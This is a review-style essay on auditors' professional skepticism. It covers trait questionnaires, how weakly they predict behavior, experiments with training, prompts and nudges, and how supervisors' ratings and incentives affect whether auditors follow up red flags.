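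Distrust predicted these judgments and decisions better than the Hurtt score did, particularly when risk was higher. According to Koch and colleagues, when risk was low, the Hurtt score helped explain how the auditors in this study assessed management's explanation, but it had little predictive power when risk was high.

Quadackers and colleagues argue that this supports presumptive doubt as the appropriate attitude, because the standards call for more skepticism when risk is higher. The experiment is good evidence that distrust predicts suspicion, but it doesn't show that the suspicion was justified. The study counted auditors as more skeptical if they rated fraud as more likely or budgeted more hours, and distrustful people would be expected to do both whether or not the accounts contained a misstatement.

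In the 2009 dissertation's sample, trust rose with rank. Partners were the most trusting auditors, yet they also made the most skeptical judgments and decisions. Quadackers suggests that partners compensate for their trusting nature. They may also know more about what can go wrong. A firm that hired using the reversed Rotter scale would have preferred its juniors to its partners, although the partners behaved more skeptically.

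On the Hurtt scale, by contrast, the German averages rose slightly with rank, from 133.3 for assistants and seniors to 137.8 for partners and directors, but the difference could easily be chance. Of the traits the scale measures, only self-esteem and autonomy clearly increased. Auditors may grow more confident as they are promoted, or firms may promote the confident ones. *Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Hardies, Janssen and colleagues, 2020), a larger survey of 663 auditors, found that partners and managers were more skeptical than seniors and staff. So whether senior auditors appear more skeptical by nature than junior ones depends partly on which questionnaire researchers use.

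### How well scores predict behavior

The Hurtt scale is useful to an audit firm only if people with high scores behave more skeptically at work. Khan and Oczkowski gathered 72 correlations between trait measures and skeptical judgments or actions, from 14 studies. The average correlation was 0.14, and 17 of the 72 were negative.

A correlation of 0.14 is small. If both measures follow bell curves, about 54 of every 100 auditors with above-average questionnaire scores would also behave more skeptically than average, compared with 50 if scores and behavior were unrelated. Journals tend to favor positive results, which inflates averages like this one. When Khan and Oczkowski corrected for that, the correlation fell to about 0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. At that correlation, about 51 of the 100 auditors would behave more skeptically than average.

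The corrected figure is uncertain. The correction assumes that small studies report larger correlations because those with weak results go unpublished, but small studies may also differ in design. Once the researchers accounted for design, the evidence of publication bias disappeared. The studies also measured different outcomes. One measured ethical judgment. Another, which lowered correlations by about 0.16, measured how much support auditors thought they got from their partners, and that is not a skeptical action. Still, even the uncorrected average is so low that a firm would gain very little by hiring on questionnaire scores.

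In Khan and Oczkowski's pooled results, correlations were about 0.07 lower in low-risk cases, and distrust in the Dutch experiment followed the same pattern. These findings do not fit one explanation for the weak link. Koch and colleagues suspected that fraud cases hide the effect of traits, because an obviously suspicious case makes almost everyone doubtful. If so, traits should matter most when risk is low. A doubting temperament may instead make little difference until a case gives some reason for doubt.

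The pooled analysis conflicts with the Dutch experiment on which questionnaire to use. Its studies that used the reversed Rotter scale reported correlations about 0.08 lower than the rest. The Dutch comparison deserves more weight here because the same auditors completed both scales and worked on the same task, while the pooled analysis compares different people doing different tasks. The 0.08 difference was also well within the range of chance under the strictest test applied.

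### Mindset, attitude and temporary states

Nolder and Kadous attribute the weak link to how general the statements are. They draw on the psychologist Icek Ajzen's argument that a disposition predicts behavior better when both are equally specific. An auditor who agrees with "I think that learning is exciting" may be no more likely than anyone else to ask for the delivery note on a particular sale. The Hurtt scale is deliberately general so that researchers can use it in any setting, but by this argument its generality is why it predicts so little in a particular setting.

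They propose instead measuring the mindset and attitude that they say make up skepticism, during a specific task. To measure mindset, researchers would look at how auditors process evidence, including how open they are to new information and whether they look mainly for support. To measure attitude, researchers would ask auditors about their beliefs and feelings toward a particular claim. For example, the auditor of the furniture maker's bad-debt allowance might say how likely it is that 2% is too low, and how uneasy they feel about the finance director's explanation.

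These measures should predict behavior better, partly because an auditor who says that the allowance worries them is already likely to test it. But their answer doesn't explain why they worried when a colleague did not, and a firm cannot collect it before hiring them. A measure of unease also has the same limitation as a count of flags. The mindset measures are more promising, because looking for evidence on both sides helps an auditor tell sound claims from unsound ones without becoming more suspicious.

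*Nudging auditors' unconscious to improve performance on an accounting estimate task* used this account in an experiment. Skeptical wording in the materials improved the quality of auditors' thinking and kept their concern high, while conventional wording left them less concerned. Their level of concern mainly drove how much testing they recommended. This supports Nolder and Kadous's claim that feelings help turn a judgment into an action. It also means that changing the wording, but not the evidence, can alter the concern that leads auditors to do more tests.

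Hardies, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Field-Based Evidence to Understand the Antecedents to Auditors' Skeptical Actions*, asked more than 600 auditors from six firms about their skeptical actions on one of their own audits. Auditors' intentions to act skeptically depended more on social norms than on their attitudes toward acting skeptically. An attitude toward acting skeptically is different from doubt about a claim in the financial statements, so the finding does not refute the mindset-and-attitude account. But an auditor may doubt the allowance and still keep quiet because nobody else on the team asks awkward questions.

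Trait skepticism was among the most important predictors in the same study, along with the firm's professional orientation and the auditor's sense of accountability. The apparent contrast with a correlation near zero may arise because the auditors reported their own actions. People who see themselves as questioning are likely to remember their past audits that way too, which would produce a link even if high and low scorers had done identical work.

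Hurtt's framework included state skepticism from the start, so Hurtt's defenders can fairly reject the charge that it ignores the situation. In the framework, trait and state skepticism both contribute to a skeptical mindset, which leads to behavior. Nolder and Kadous acknowledge that the framework includes both, and their complaint applies mainly to researchers who use a trait score as if it measured the whole framework.

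Robinson (2011), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of Goal Framing and Time Pressure*, points out that the framework left open how trait and state skepticism are related. Robinson developed a separate scale for state skepticism and tested it in an experiment. Auditors under greater time pressure had lower state skepticism, and both trait and state influenced skeptical behavior. A firm can therefore influence skepticism through the deadlines it sets as well as its hiring.

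Robinson's definition of skepticism leans toward presumptive doubt, so a lower state score means less suspicion. This could be harmful if auditors in a hurry overlook a missing shipping record, or harmless if they only drop inquiries that would have led nowhere. As with factory inspectors late in a shift, the remedy depends on whether their threshold for raising a concern has risen or they have become worse at telling real problems from false alarms.

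### Whether high scorers catch more errors

Self-report questionnaires can rank people by how skeptical they believe they are. To find out whether the highest scorers catch more errors, researchers have to give them work that contains errors.

Koch and colleagues report that in a 2008 experiment by Hurtt, Eining and Plumlee, auditors with higher Hurtt scores found more contradictions in a set of audit working papers and thought of more explanations for possible errors, especially when something in the setting had already aroused some skepticism. IFAC describes a similar finding from a 2015 paper by Hurtt and colleagues, in which high scorers detected inconsistencies in documentation on debt and inventory. These results are the best support for the scale because they link scores to what auditors found, which a flattering self-image cannot inflate. They show that high scorers catch more problems,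 but not necessarily that they are better at telling real problems from false alarms.

Other experiments, several of which Koch and colleagues summarize, found weaker relations between Hurtt scores and judgment. Carpenter and Reimers found no relation between the scores and auditors' assessments of fraud risk. Popova found no relation with participants' initial assessments, but those with higher scores were more critical of later evidence. Peytcheva gave students and auditors a reasoning task about testing hypotheses, and higher scores went with better performance among the students but not among the auditors. Professional training and habits may replace whatever the trait contributes in beginners.

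Koch and colleagues instead looked for recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the latest information when the evidence is mixed. The order of the evidence should not affect an auditor's conclusion, so any effect is a mistake. The experimenter can therefore measure mistakes rather than assume that more doubt is better.

In the first experiment, 161 auditors estimated the chance that a financially troubled company would stay in business for another year. They then read two encouraging and two discouraging pieces of evidence and revised the estimate after each one. Auditors who read the good news last raised their estimates by 8.4 percentage points on average, while those who read it first lowered theirs by 4.0, a difference of 12.4 points due to order alone.

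Auditors with higher total Hurtt scores did not reliably show less of this bias. Those who scored higher on the three evidence-related characteristics did show less, but the result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.087). The order of the evidence made a difference of 16.5 points among low scorers on those characteristics and 7.6 among high scorers. The high scorers still responded to the evidence, as the good news raised their estimates by 20 to 27 points. But auditors with experience in the client's industry, steel, also showed less bias, and the statistical evidence for that was stronger (p = 0.030). This fits Nelson's emphasis on knowledge at least as well as the idea of a skeptical personality.

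In the second experiment, 92 auditors received eight longer pieces of evidence all at once. The order of the evidence made a difference of 11.7 points. Auditors with higher Hurtt scores said they had thought harder about the case, and those who said so showed somewhat less recency bias, though the statistical support for that was again marginal. The score had no direct effect on the bias. Since the auditors rated their own effort, the relationship between score and effort may reflect how they like to see themselves.

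In the second experiment, auditors with higher Hurtt scores ended up relatively more optimistic about the company, whatever the order of the evidence. If the scale measured suspicion, they should have been more pessimistic. In the first experiment, a high score also made no difference to how relevant auditors found the evidence. The scale may therefore measure something closer to carefulness, which would be encouraging if the aim is to improve auditors' judgment and not just make them more doubtful. But auditors who are less affected by order can still be wrong, and the experiments measured how far their estimates moved, not how accurate they were.

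Outside the laboratory, Belgian researchers have compared audit partners' skepticism scores with the opinions they signed. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes their study of 136 Belgian partners and 19,200 yearly reports on financially distressed companies from 2008 to 2017. About 26% of the reports carried a going-concern opinion, which warns readers that a company may be unable to stay in business. Highly skeptical partners were about 2.6 percentage points more likely to issue one, and the link was stronger among partners with broader industry experience or more clients.

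The 2016 conference paper *Does Professional Skepticism Affect Audit Quality?* also examined distressed Belgian companies, using both the Hurtt and Rotter scales. More skeptical auditors again issued more warnings, and their clients' profits depended less on discretionary accounting adjustments, a common sign of manipulation. But the link was weak at Big Four firms. According to Khan and Oczkowski, Knechel and colleagues found a similar split in Sweden, where skeptical auditors gave more critical opinions at smaller firms but not at the Big Four. Large firms' procedures may make up for a trusting partner. If so, a smaller firm might benefit more from copying those procedures than from testing its partners' personalities.

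The Belgian difference amounts to 26 extra warnings for every 1,000 reports on distressed companies. If most of those 26 companies later failed, the skeptical partners saw trouble that others missed. If most survived, the partners mainly had a lower threshold for issuing warnings and alarmed lenders and suppliers needlessly. Going-concern opinions are unusually well suited to settling this, because it is clear within a year or two which companies failed.

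## Experiments that try to train skepticism

To test whether skepticism can be trained, researchers have to train or prompt some people, leave others alone, and give both groups the same work. Comparing skeptical auditors with trusting ones can't show whether training would make the trusting ones skeptical.

### Telling auditors their scores

Some audit firms began telling staff their Hurtt scores after the PCAOB raised concerns about skepticism, and these firms also urge low scorers to be more skeptical. Saiewitz and colleagues tested this practice with participants who completed the Hurtt scale and, one week later, examined two simulated exceptions to confirmations of accounts receivable. To confirm a debt, an auditor asks the customer how much it owes, and an exception is a reply that disagrees with the company's books. If a shop replies that it owes the furniture maker $40,000 and the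 ledger shows $90,000, the shop's last payment may still be in the post, or someone may have invented a sale.

The researchers gave each participant their score, the prompt to be more skeptical, both, or neither. Those who received both took more skeptical actions than the control group and judged the exceptions more accurately. Taken alone, that result would give a firm reason to keep the practice.

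Score feedback increased skeptical actions but did not make judgments more accurate, so it added work without helping people find more of the problems. The prompt made judgments more accurate without increasing skeptical actions. The Hurtt score did not predict how skeptically people behaved, so the feedback may have misinformed them about themselves.

Feedback seems to have lowered people's threshold, since they followed up more exceptions but were no better at telling them apart. The prompt improved accuracy, which is harder to explain, because a bare instruction to be more skeptical might be expected to move only the threshold, as the instructions to jurors did. Perhaps the prompt led people to read the replies more carefully, while a score led them to think about their own character. Two exceptions are weak support for a claim about accuracy, and the benefit might not extend to other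 kinds of evidence.

It is also unclear how much an audit gains from better judgments that lead to no additional action. The audit improves if auditors aim the same number of inquiries at the right exceptions, but the accounts stay wrong if they judge an exception correctly and then do what they would have done anyway. Still, a firm that uses this practice has little reason to keep the questionnaire, since the score does not identify who needs the prompt. The firm could give the prompt to everyone.

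### Teaching the disposition in a classroom

Universities have tried to raise skepticism through ordinary teaching. In early 2021, Healy, Murphy and colleagues measured skepticism in two groups of Irish postgraduate accounting students before and after an audit module (*Can we teach professional scepticism?*). One group had traditional lectures, and the other had lectures and a video case study about behavior and judgment. Sixty students completed the first questionnaire and 53 the second, and the researchers could match 39 students across both.

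The scores did not change in either group, and gender and earlier audit work made no difference. But a sample of 39 can miss a modest change. If two sittings of the questionnaire correlate at about 0.7, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of roughly a third of a standard deviation, or about five points on the Hurtt scale. It could reliably detect a difference between the two teaching methods only if that difference was about twice as large.

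Even a precise result of no change would not mean that the students learned nothing useful. The case study was about judgment, but the researchers measured what students reported about themselves. A student could have become much better at spotting a weak explanation while still agreeing only mildly that they like to learn. Under Nelson's model, in which traits are fixed before audit training begins, the scores should stay stable.

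Healy and colleagues also compared the students with 392 professional auditors in Ireland. The students scored about the same as trainees and seniors, but lower than managers, directors and partners. The researchers conclude that skepticism is hard to change quickly but grows with experience and seniority. However, they compared different people at one point in time, so, as with the German auditors, the pattern could also arise if more skeptical auditors are more likely to be promoted.

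Their follow-up, *Developing Professional Scepticism*, compared 31 trainees, who averaged seven years' work experience, with 66 master's students. The trainees scored higher, particularly on autonomy and reflection, but audit experience and other kinds of work experience had the same effect on scores. This suggests that the scale is probably measuring maturity or confidence in part, so a firm can't take a rise in the score as a sign that its staff have learned to doubt the right things.

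A course with more specific content had more effect. In *The Incremental Benefits of a Forensic Accounting Course on Skepticism*, Carpenter, Durtschi and Gaynor (2011) tested students on the first day of a course on investigating fraud, on the last day and seven months later. They compared these students with students who had finished a typical two-course audit sequence and with a panel of fraud experts.

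In the test case, which was similar to the furniture maker's, a company had recorded an unusually small expense for bad debts. After the course, students rated the risk higher than they had on the first day and higher than the untrained students did. The researchers then presented possible signs of fraud and asked for a revised rating. Again the trained students gave higher ratings than before the course, and their ratings no longer differed significantly from the experts'. The effect was still there seven months later, a long delay for this field.

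Carpenter and colleagues treat higher risk ratings as greater skepticism, so most of their results show increased doubt. Their comparison with experts is more informative because it can show whether students became too skeptical. On one measure, the relevance of signs of fraud, trained students generally gave higher ratings than the experts, while untrained students gave lower ones. By the experts' standard, the course seems to have moved students from too little concern about these signs to too much.

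A matching case in which the bad-debt expense was small for a legitimate reason would have shown whether the students had also become better at telling fraud from honest accounting.

### Teaching a way of thinking

Other researchers taught auditors a procedure instead of trying to change their attitude. In *Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills*, Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015) trained lower-level auditors, who increasingly perform analytical procedures but do them less well than managers and partners. In these procedures, the auditor compares a figure with the value expected from the rest of the business and then has to explain any difference.

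The training has two steps. Suppose a furniture maker's profit margin rises from 30% to 36% in a year when timber becomes more expensive. In divergent thinking, the auditor lists possible explanations: the company raised its prices, found a cheaper supplier, counted some stock twice, or recorded ordinary costs as assets. In convergent thinking, the auditor tests each explanation against the facts and eliminates those that don't fit. For example, a cheaper supplier cannot explain a rise that began three months before the company signed the supply contract.

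One group learned both steps, another learned only divergent thinking, and a control group learned neither. Auditors trained only in divergent thinking produced more and better explanations than the control group. Those who learned both steps did even better at this, and were also more likely to think of the correct explanation and choose it.

This experiment is some of the best evidence that training can improve discrimination. Suspicion alone might lead auditors to think of more possibilities, which is close to what the standards call a questioning mind, but they can't identify the correct one through suspicion alone. The experiment covered one unusual situation, so it doesn't show how the trained auditors would handle figures that look odd but turn out to be fine. In principle, the elimination step should help there too, because auditors can use it to rule out a concern as well as to keep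 one.

A lighter treatment puts auditors in a particular mindset before they start. Psychologists distinguish a deliberative mindset, in which someone is still weighing whether to do something, from an implemental mindset, in which they have decided and are working out how. Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015), in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, found that auditors in a deliberative mindset were better at identifying unreasonable accounting estimates.

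Estimates are a natural place to try such training. *Exploring the scholarly inquiry of Kathryn Kadous* (Emory Business, 2015) explains that the senior auditors who sign off on accounts gather information from the company, from auditors working under them and from outside specialists. A fact that undermines an estimate may therefore be in a different part of the file. At the furniture maker, the sales team's notes about struggling retailers could contradict the 2% bad-debt allowance, but nobody will notice unless someone compares them.

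The rate at which auditors spot unreasonable estimates doesn't measure how often they wrongly reject reasonable ones, but Griffith and colleagues also examined why the rate rose. The auditors improved because they found contradictory information in different parts of the audit, used it, and thought more critically about the evidence. Further analyses indicated that they were thinking differently, not just working harder. Auditors who had only become more willing to reject estimates would not have needed to find the contradictions. Still, the number of reasonable estimates that auditors like those in the study reject would be better evidence than an account of how they reached the right answer.

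In *The Influence of Mindsets on Professional Skepticism in Auditors*, experienced auditors played a senior auditor evaluating a client's fair value estimate, and the instructions for documenting evidence evoked one mindset or the other. A control group had nothing to document. Auditors in the deliberative mindset were more skeptical, on several measures, than both other groups, though the complexity of the task may have interfered. The practical attraction is that a firm could build such an instruction into its forms. (Offering auditors a reward for an effective plan to detect fraud can also evoke a deliberative mindset, according to *Eliciting deliberative and implemental mindsets in audit planning*.)

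IFAC lists several other prompts in its review of research from 2013 to 2015. Auditors became more skeptical after thinking about their profession's norms, after a reminder of what they found rewarding in their work, and after reading a story with a metaphor about deceitful sources. The reminder about rewarding work also improved their judgment on complex tasks and reduced their excessive reliance on specialists. But Wolfe and colleagues found that auditors who thought intuitively were more skeptical, and concluded that skepticism tends to fall when analysis displaces intuition.

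That finding seems to conflict with the case for deliberation. Both might be right if intuition is good at noticing possible problems and deliberation is good at checking whether they are real. An experimenter who records only how doubtful people are can't separate these effects, and would conclude that two opposite prompts have the same benefit. A story about deceit would probably also make people start out expecting deceit, which would help the audit if the next client is lying and harm it if not.

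As Nolder and Kadous would expect, one task can also set an auditor's mindset for the next, accidentally doing what the prompts do. According to *Can Multitasking Influence Professional Skepticism?*, auditors who had just completed a task requiring concrete thinking were more skeptical in a later, unrelated task when that task's evidence was narrow and complete.

The board that writes the international ethics code for accountants did not wait for this to be settled before adding mindset to the code, effective 31 December 2021. The research on mindsets may have contributed to that decision, according to *A study of auditors' professional skepticism*.

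### Listening for deception

In *Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) studied whether auditors can tell when an executive is deceiving them. They gave experienced auditors statements that chief executives had made on earnings conference calls, in which a company's leaders discuss its results. Some statements came from companies the researchers classed as fraud companies because they were later linked to fraud, a regulator's investigation or a class-action lawsuit (Ciciora, 2017). The rest came from nonfraud companies.

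The researchers also told some auditors, chosen at random, that signs of cognitive dissonance in speech help in detecting deception. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when what they say conflicts with what they believe. Auditors who weren't told this judged the fraud companies less accurately than the nonfraud companies, while those who were told showed no such gap.

An instruction can close the gap between auditors' accuracy on deceptive and honest executives without improving their ability to tell the two apart. Suppose auditors without the instruction correctly judge 40% of deceptive executives and 70% of honest ones, which gives a d′ of 0.27. With the instruction, they correctly judge 55% of each, which gives a d′ of 0.25. They catch more deceivers only because they accuse more honest people.

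Hobson and colleagues also found that instructed auditors described red flags more extensively for the fraud companies and more accurately identified the parts of the statements that related to the fraud. These findings suggest that the instruction did more than make auditors more suspicious, since suspicion alone would not have helped them identify those parts.

Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois that the instruction works only for people with experience and ability. He said that bright new auditors tend to see fraud where none exists, and over time they learn not to cry wolf. Hobson added that very experienced auditors subconsciously try to avoid false positives. By this account, an auditor's threshold for suspecting fraud rises over a career, and the instruction lowers it again. But any listener can lower their threshold, so if the instruction needs experience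 to work, it probably also helps auditors use knowledge they have learned to ignore.

### Wording, nudges and defaults

The lightest treatments change a few words in what auditors read. *Nudging auditors' unconscious to improve performance on an accounting estimate task* reports an experiment by Nolder, Ratzinger-Sakel and Theis with 58 experienced auditors from three Big Four firms. The auditors evaluated an accounting estimate made by a fictitious German electronics manufacturer, answered questions about it, read a firm's guidance on how to check such estimates, and then answered the same questions again. For half of them, the guidance included the words "receptive", "open", "alert", "objective" and "unbiased". For the others, it used verbs from the international standard on estimates, such as "test" and "review".

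Auditors who read the skeptical wording came up with more valid arguments both for and against management's estimate. This is encouraging, because a merely suspicious auditor would have argued only against it. The auditors who read the skeptical wording also judged better whether the estimate was reasonable, and agreed with one another more closely. Agreement is weak evidence of quality, because auditors can all be wrong together, but it does suggest that their judgments depended less on which auditor made them.

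The wording kept auditors' concern high but did not change how much further testing they recommended. The prompt that Saiewitz and colleagues tested likewise improved judgment without changing action. A firm that wants its auditors to request a particular document, such as the delivery note, may need to tell them to do so.

Gajewski, Heimann and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing auditors' professional skepticism through nudges*, tried two short messages. The first used a social norm, telling auditors that people their age perform very well on audits because they pay attention to detail and notice aggressive reporting, meaning accounting that overstates a company's performance. The second asked for justification. It warned that superiors and regulators scrutinize audits and that some auditors had recently faced sanctions for missing aggressive items, and it asked participants to imagine having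 to defend their opinion in person. Teye (2023), in *Behavioral Biases and Nudges in Auditing*, gives the details of both experiments.

In the online experiment, 100 French auditors with up to a year's experience read 14 pieces of evidence about a company and rated how aggressive its reporting was on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 6.43 without a message, 6.50 with the social norm, 6.20 with the justification message and 7.19 with both. Neither message had a detectable effect alone. Teye reports that the combination differed significantly from the control group, but if the four groups were about equal in size, that difference of 0.76 points is only about 1.6 standard errors. All the auditors rated the same material, in which three of the 14 items were aggressive, but nobody established the correct rating, so the experiment measured how much they doubted the reporting and not how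 accurately they judged it.

The laboratory experiment came closer to testing skill. Twenty young auditors in Canada examined four fictitious companies, each with three aggressive items and 11 sound ones, while a device tracked their eyes. They picked out the items they considered aggressive. On average, they found 1.4 of the three aggressive items when they received a message and 0.93 when they didn't. The p-value was 0.04 in a one-tailed test, which doesn't account for the possibility that the messages make auditors find fewer aggressive items. In a two-tailed test, it would be about 0.09.

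Teye's score counted the aggressive items that auditors found but not the sound items they flagged by mistake. The hit rate rose from 31% to 47%, but if the share of sound items flagged had also risen from 10% to 19%, about one more per company, d′ would have stayed about the same. With 11 sound items per company, the experiment could have shown whether auditors got better at telling the two kinds of item apart or just flagged more of both. Most studies in this field can't show this, and the published measure doesn't either.

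The eye-movement evidence has a similar weakness. After reading a message, auditors looked at the items sooner, fixed their eyes on them more often and returned to them more. Teye concludes that the messages raise skepticism partly by increasing visual attention. But every auditor did the task without a message first, so they had already practiced on one company when the messages appeared. Practice could change both where people look and how many problems they find.

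*The Effect of Cognitive Load and Default Nudges*, from 2026, has a clearer result. Participants did an audit task, some while holding a pattern of dots in memory, and some also saw a preselected answer. The memory load only slowed people down. A preselected answer made them faster and, under load, more accurate, but only when it matched the most probable response. When it did not, accuracy fell. *Publication de Jean-François Gajewski dans le journal of Behavioral Decision Making*, a notice of the study from the research laboratory LARJE, calls default answers a very good tool for helping auditors decide correctly but doesn't mention that they can also reduce accuracy.

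The omitted half matters more for auditing. In the earlier example, 950 of the 1,000 sales entries are sound, so the most probable answer for any entry is "sound". A default of "sound" would help auditors on the 950 entries that need no attention and mislead them on the 50 that do. A default can help with the difficult entries only if whoever sets it already has some way to recognize them.

Extra instructions can make auditors more likely to accept a false explanation. Ballou studied audit reviewers with specialist knowledge of financial services, who had to decide whether to accept a client's explanation. A decision aid that helped them retrieve relevant facts from memory reduced the risk of accepting a false one. An instruction to write review notes increased that risk, although such notes look like evidence of skepticism in an audit file.

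### Trait, mindset or skill

These experiments aimed at three different things: the trait that questionnaires measure, a momentary mindset, and a specific skill.

| Target | Study and treatment | Evidence of more doubt | Evidence of better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait score | Healy and colleagues: audit module | None | Not measured |
| Trait score | Saiewitz and colleagues: score feedback | More skeptical actions | None |
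| Mindset | Saiewitz and colleagues: prompt | No more actions | More accurate judgments |
| Mindset | Griffith and colleagues: deliberative mindset | Not the main outcome | More unreasonable estimates identified, through contradictory evidence |
| Mindset | *Nudging auditors' unconscious*: skeptical wording | More concern, no more testing | More valid arguments on both sides |
| Mindset | Teye: two messages | Higher ratings when combined | More aggressive items found, false alarms not scored |
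| Skill | Carpenter and colleagues: forensic course | Higher risk ratings | Risk ratings near the experts', but signs of fraud overrated |
| Skill | Plumlee and colleagues: two-step thinking | Not the main outcome | Correct explanation chosen more often |
| Skill | Hobson and colleagues: signs of deception | Less reluctance to suspect | Better descriptions of red flags |

Trait skepticism is the worst target for training. Teaching did not change people's scores, and acting on the scores created more work without improving accuracy. Both results fit the weak link between Hurtt scores and behavior, which means that raising a score would achieve almost nothing.

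The results for mindset and skill overlap, despite the separate labels. Hobson and colleagues used only a short instruction, which looked like a prompt but drew on years of experience. Plumlee and colleagues taught a method that has little to do with accounting and that a doctor or a mechanic could also use. The more successful treatments direct people to do something with the evidence: gather arguments on both sides, look for contradictions between files, or eliminate explanations that don't fit. Treatments that tell people how skeptical they are, or how much others expect of them, have mostly changed how much people doubt. The prompt to be more skeptical is an exception, and a second experiment on it would be more useful than a test of another new prompt.

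### How far the results can be trusted

Objections to student samples apply mainly to the classroom studies, since Griffith and colleagues, Hobson and colleagues, and Nolder and her coauthors all tested practicing auditors. Results from beginners may still mislead. If new auditors tend to see fraud where there is none and veterans tend to overlook it, as Peecher and Hobson believe, then training that increases suspicion could worsen a recruit's judgment but improve a partner's. Students are the wrong people for testing whether training reduces the complacency that comes with experience, because they have not had time to develop it.

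The short time between treatment and test is a more serious problem for the prompts. The two nudge experiments lasted 36 and 41 minutes on average, while an audit can go on for months. The forensic course is the only treatment here tested after more than half a year. Its effect persisted, which suggests that knowledge lasts longer than mood, though nobody has compared the two in the same experiment.

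Most of these studies also plant errors much more densely than an auditor would meet them. In Teye's laboratory, three of the 14 items were aggressive. If auditors there caught 47% of the aggressive items and wrongly flagged 19% of the sound ones, 40% of their flags would be correct. If they reviewed the 1,000 sales entries, of which 5% are faulty, with the same accuracy, only about 11% of their flags would be correct. A treatment that looks efficient in the laboratory can therefore overwhelm a real audit team with false alarms, even if the auditors behave the same way.

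Hobson and colleagues partly avoid this objection by using real executives and real companies, but their labels are less certain than planted errors would be. A class-action lawsuit does not prove fraud, and a company with no record of fraud may just not have been caught.

Demand effects, in which participants guess what the experimenter wants and provide it, are a serious threat to any study that measures doubt. People who have just read that regulators punish auditors for missing aggressive items, and must then rate how aggressive a company's reporting is, can easily guess what the experimenter expects. So can people who learn that their skepticism score is low and then get a chance to act skeptically.

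But participants who guess that the experimenter wants more doubt still don't know which explanation is correct or where the contradictory evidence lies. Demand effects are therefore a weaker explanation for the results of Plumlee and colleagues, or for the better accuracy that followed the prompt. Discrimination is worth scoring both because investors need it and because participants can't easily fake it to be helpful.

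None of these experiments tested mentoring, which was the most common training method among the 25 firms whose practices Gissel (2018) collected in *Professional Skepticism*. The survey covered American practitioners, mostly at small local firms. Of the auditors, 84% thought skepticism was partly inborn and partly learned, and only 3% thought it wholly inborn, so most would probably be open to training. One partner complained that some staff never trust clients about anything, while others accept whatever clients tell them. A good mentor could make the first group more trusting and the second more skeptical, which a single message to everyone cannot do, but whether mentors do this is unknown.

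IFAC proposed testing prompts in practice by putting them into audit software for some audits and not others, then comparing the results. To tell whether the prompts made auditors' doubts more accurate or just more frequent, a firm would have to record how many concerns its auditors raised, how many of those turned out to be misstatements, and what misstatements later came to light in accounts that nobody questioned.

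## Experiments that reward or punish skepticism

Several research groups have changed what auditors gain or lose by following up a doubt, usually by varying the rating a supervisor gives. Training and prompts, by contrast, leave an auditor's pay and prospects unchanged.

Most red flags have innocent explanations, so even an inquiry that was justified at the time usually finds no misstatement. It still takes hours and annoys the client. Researchers call this costly skepticism.

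### How supervisors rate a search that finds nothing

People tend to rate a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made, a tendency psychologists call the outcome effect. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated it with medical decisions and gambles. Participants had all the information the decision maker had, yet they rated the thinking as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. The participants who were asked about it felt that results should not count.

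*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) found the same effect among audit supervisors, who rated a staff auditor higher if an inquiry uncovered a misstatement than if the odd evidence had an innocent explanation, even though they acknowledged the inquiry was appropriate. *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* (Schaefer and Brazel) adds that the gap remained when the auditor had kept the supervisor informed, and even when the supervisor had approved the inquiry. Junior auditors expect supervisors to rate them this way.

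Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) replicated the experiment three years later and found the gap again. It persisted even when the auditor recorded in the budget file that the inquiry had caused the overrun. The gap was apparently not due to supervisors lacking information about where the hours went.

Both studies describe the lower rating as a penalty, but it could instead reflect the absence of a reward. Suppose supervisors rate auditors 8 out of 10 when an inquiry finds something and 5 when it finds nothing. If they would give a 6 to an auditor who never made the inquiry, they are punishing fruitless inquiries. If they would give that auditor a 5 as well, they are rewarding successful inquiries without punishing fruitless ones. Only a comparison with auditors who did not inquire can show which is true.

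In two experiments with practicing auditors, Marshall, Mullis and colleagues separated the effects of the inquiry, its outcome and the budget overrun. Supervisors rewarded inquiries that found something but did not penalize those that found nothing, even when the inquiry went over budget. This seriously challenges the 2016 interpretation, but it may matter less to the auditor than it seems, because audit firms rank staff against their peers. An auditor whose rating stays level still drops a place when a luckier colleague's rating goes up.

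Supervisors also have a legitimate reason to look at outcomes, which are some evidence of skill. Suppose 15% of a discerning auditor's inquiries find a misstatement, against 5% for an auditor who questions things almost at random. A supervisor who thinks a new auditor is equally likely to be either should raise the chance of "discerning" to 75% after one find, but lower it only to 47% after one inquiry that finds nothing. The pattern Marshall and colleagues report is close to what a sensible supervisor would do, at least one who doesn't know exactly what evidence the auditor saw.

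*Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes* reports that people judging whether an auditor was negligent gave bad outcomes too much weight when negligence was fairly unlikely and too little when it was fairly likely.

### When looking away pays

An invented example shows what a penalty for blanks would do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the furniture maker's December sale with no shipping record is a misstatement. Following it up costs the audit firm 1 unit, missing a misstatement costs it 30, and an inquiry always uncovers the truth. Inquiry then costs the firm 1 unit and saves it 0.1 × 30 = 3 units on average.

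The auditor faces different payoffs. Finding a misstatement raises the auditor's rating by 3 points, and investigating without finding one lowers it by 1. With a 10% chance of finding one, investigating changes the rating by an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6 points. The auditor therefore does better not to investigate, unless someone later discovers a misstatement the auditor missed.

| Chance that the red flag is real | Inquiry's net value to the firm | Inquiry's value to the auditor |
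|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.4 | −0.92 |
| 10% | +2 | −0.6 |
| 25% | +6.5 | 0 |
| 40% | +11 | +0.6 |

The firm gains from an inquiry whenever the chance of a misstatement is above 3.3%, but the auditor gains only when it is above 25%. An auditor who does not inquire when the chance is between these two figures may have assessed each risk accurately, in which case a course in spotting red flags would not help.

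The firm could instead penalize auditors for the misstatements they miss. But only one in ten of these flags hides a misstatement, so the penalty would have to average more than 6 points per miss to outweigh the 0.6 points an auditor saves by ignoring a flag. If only one miss in five is discovered, the penalty would have to average more than 30 points per discovered miss.

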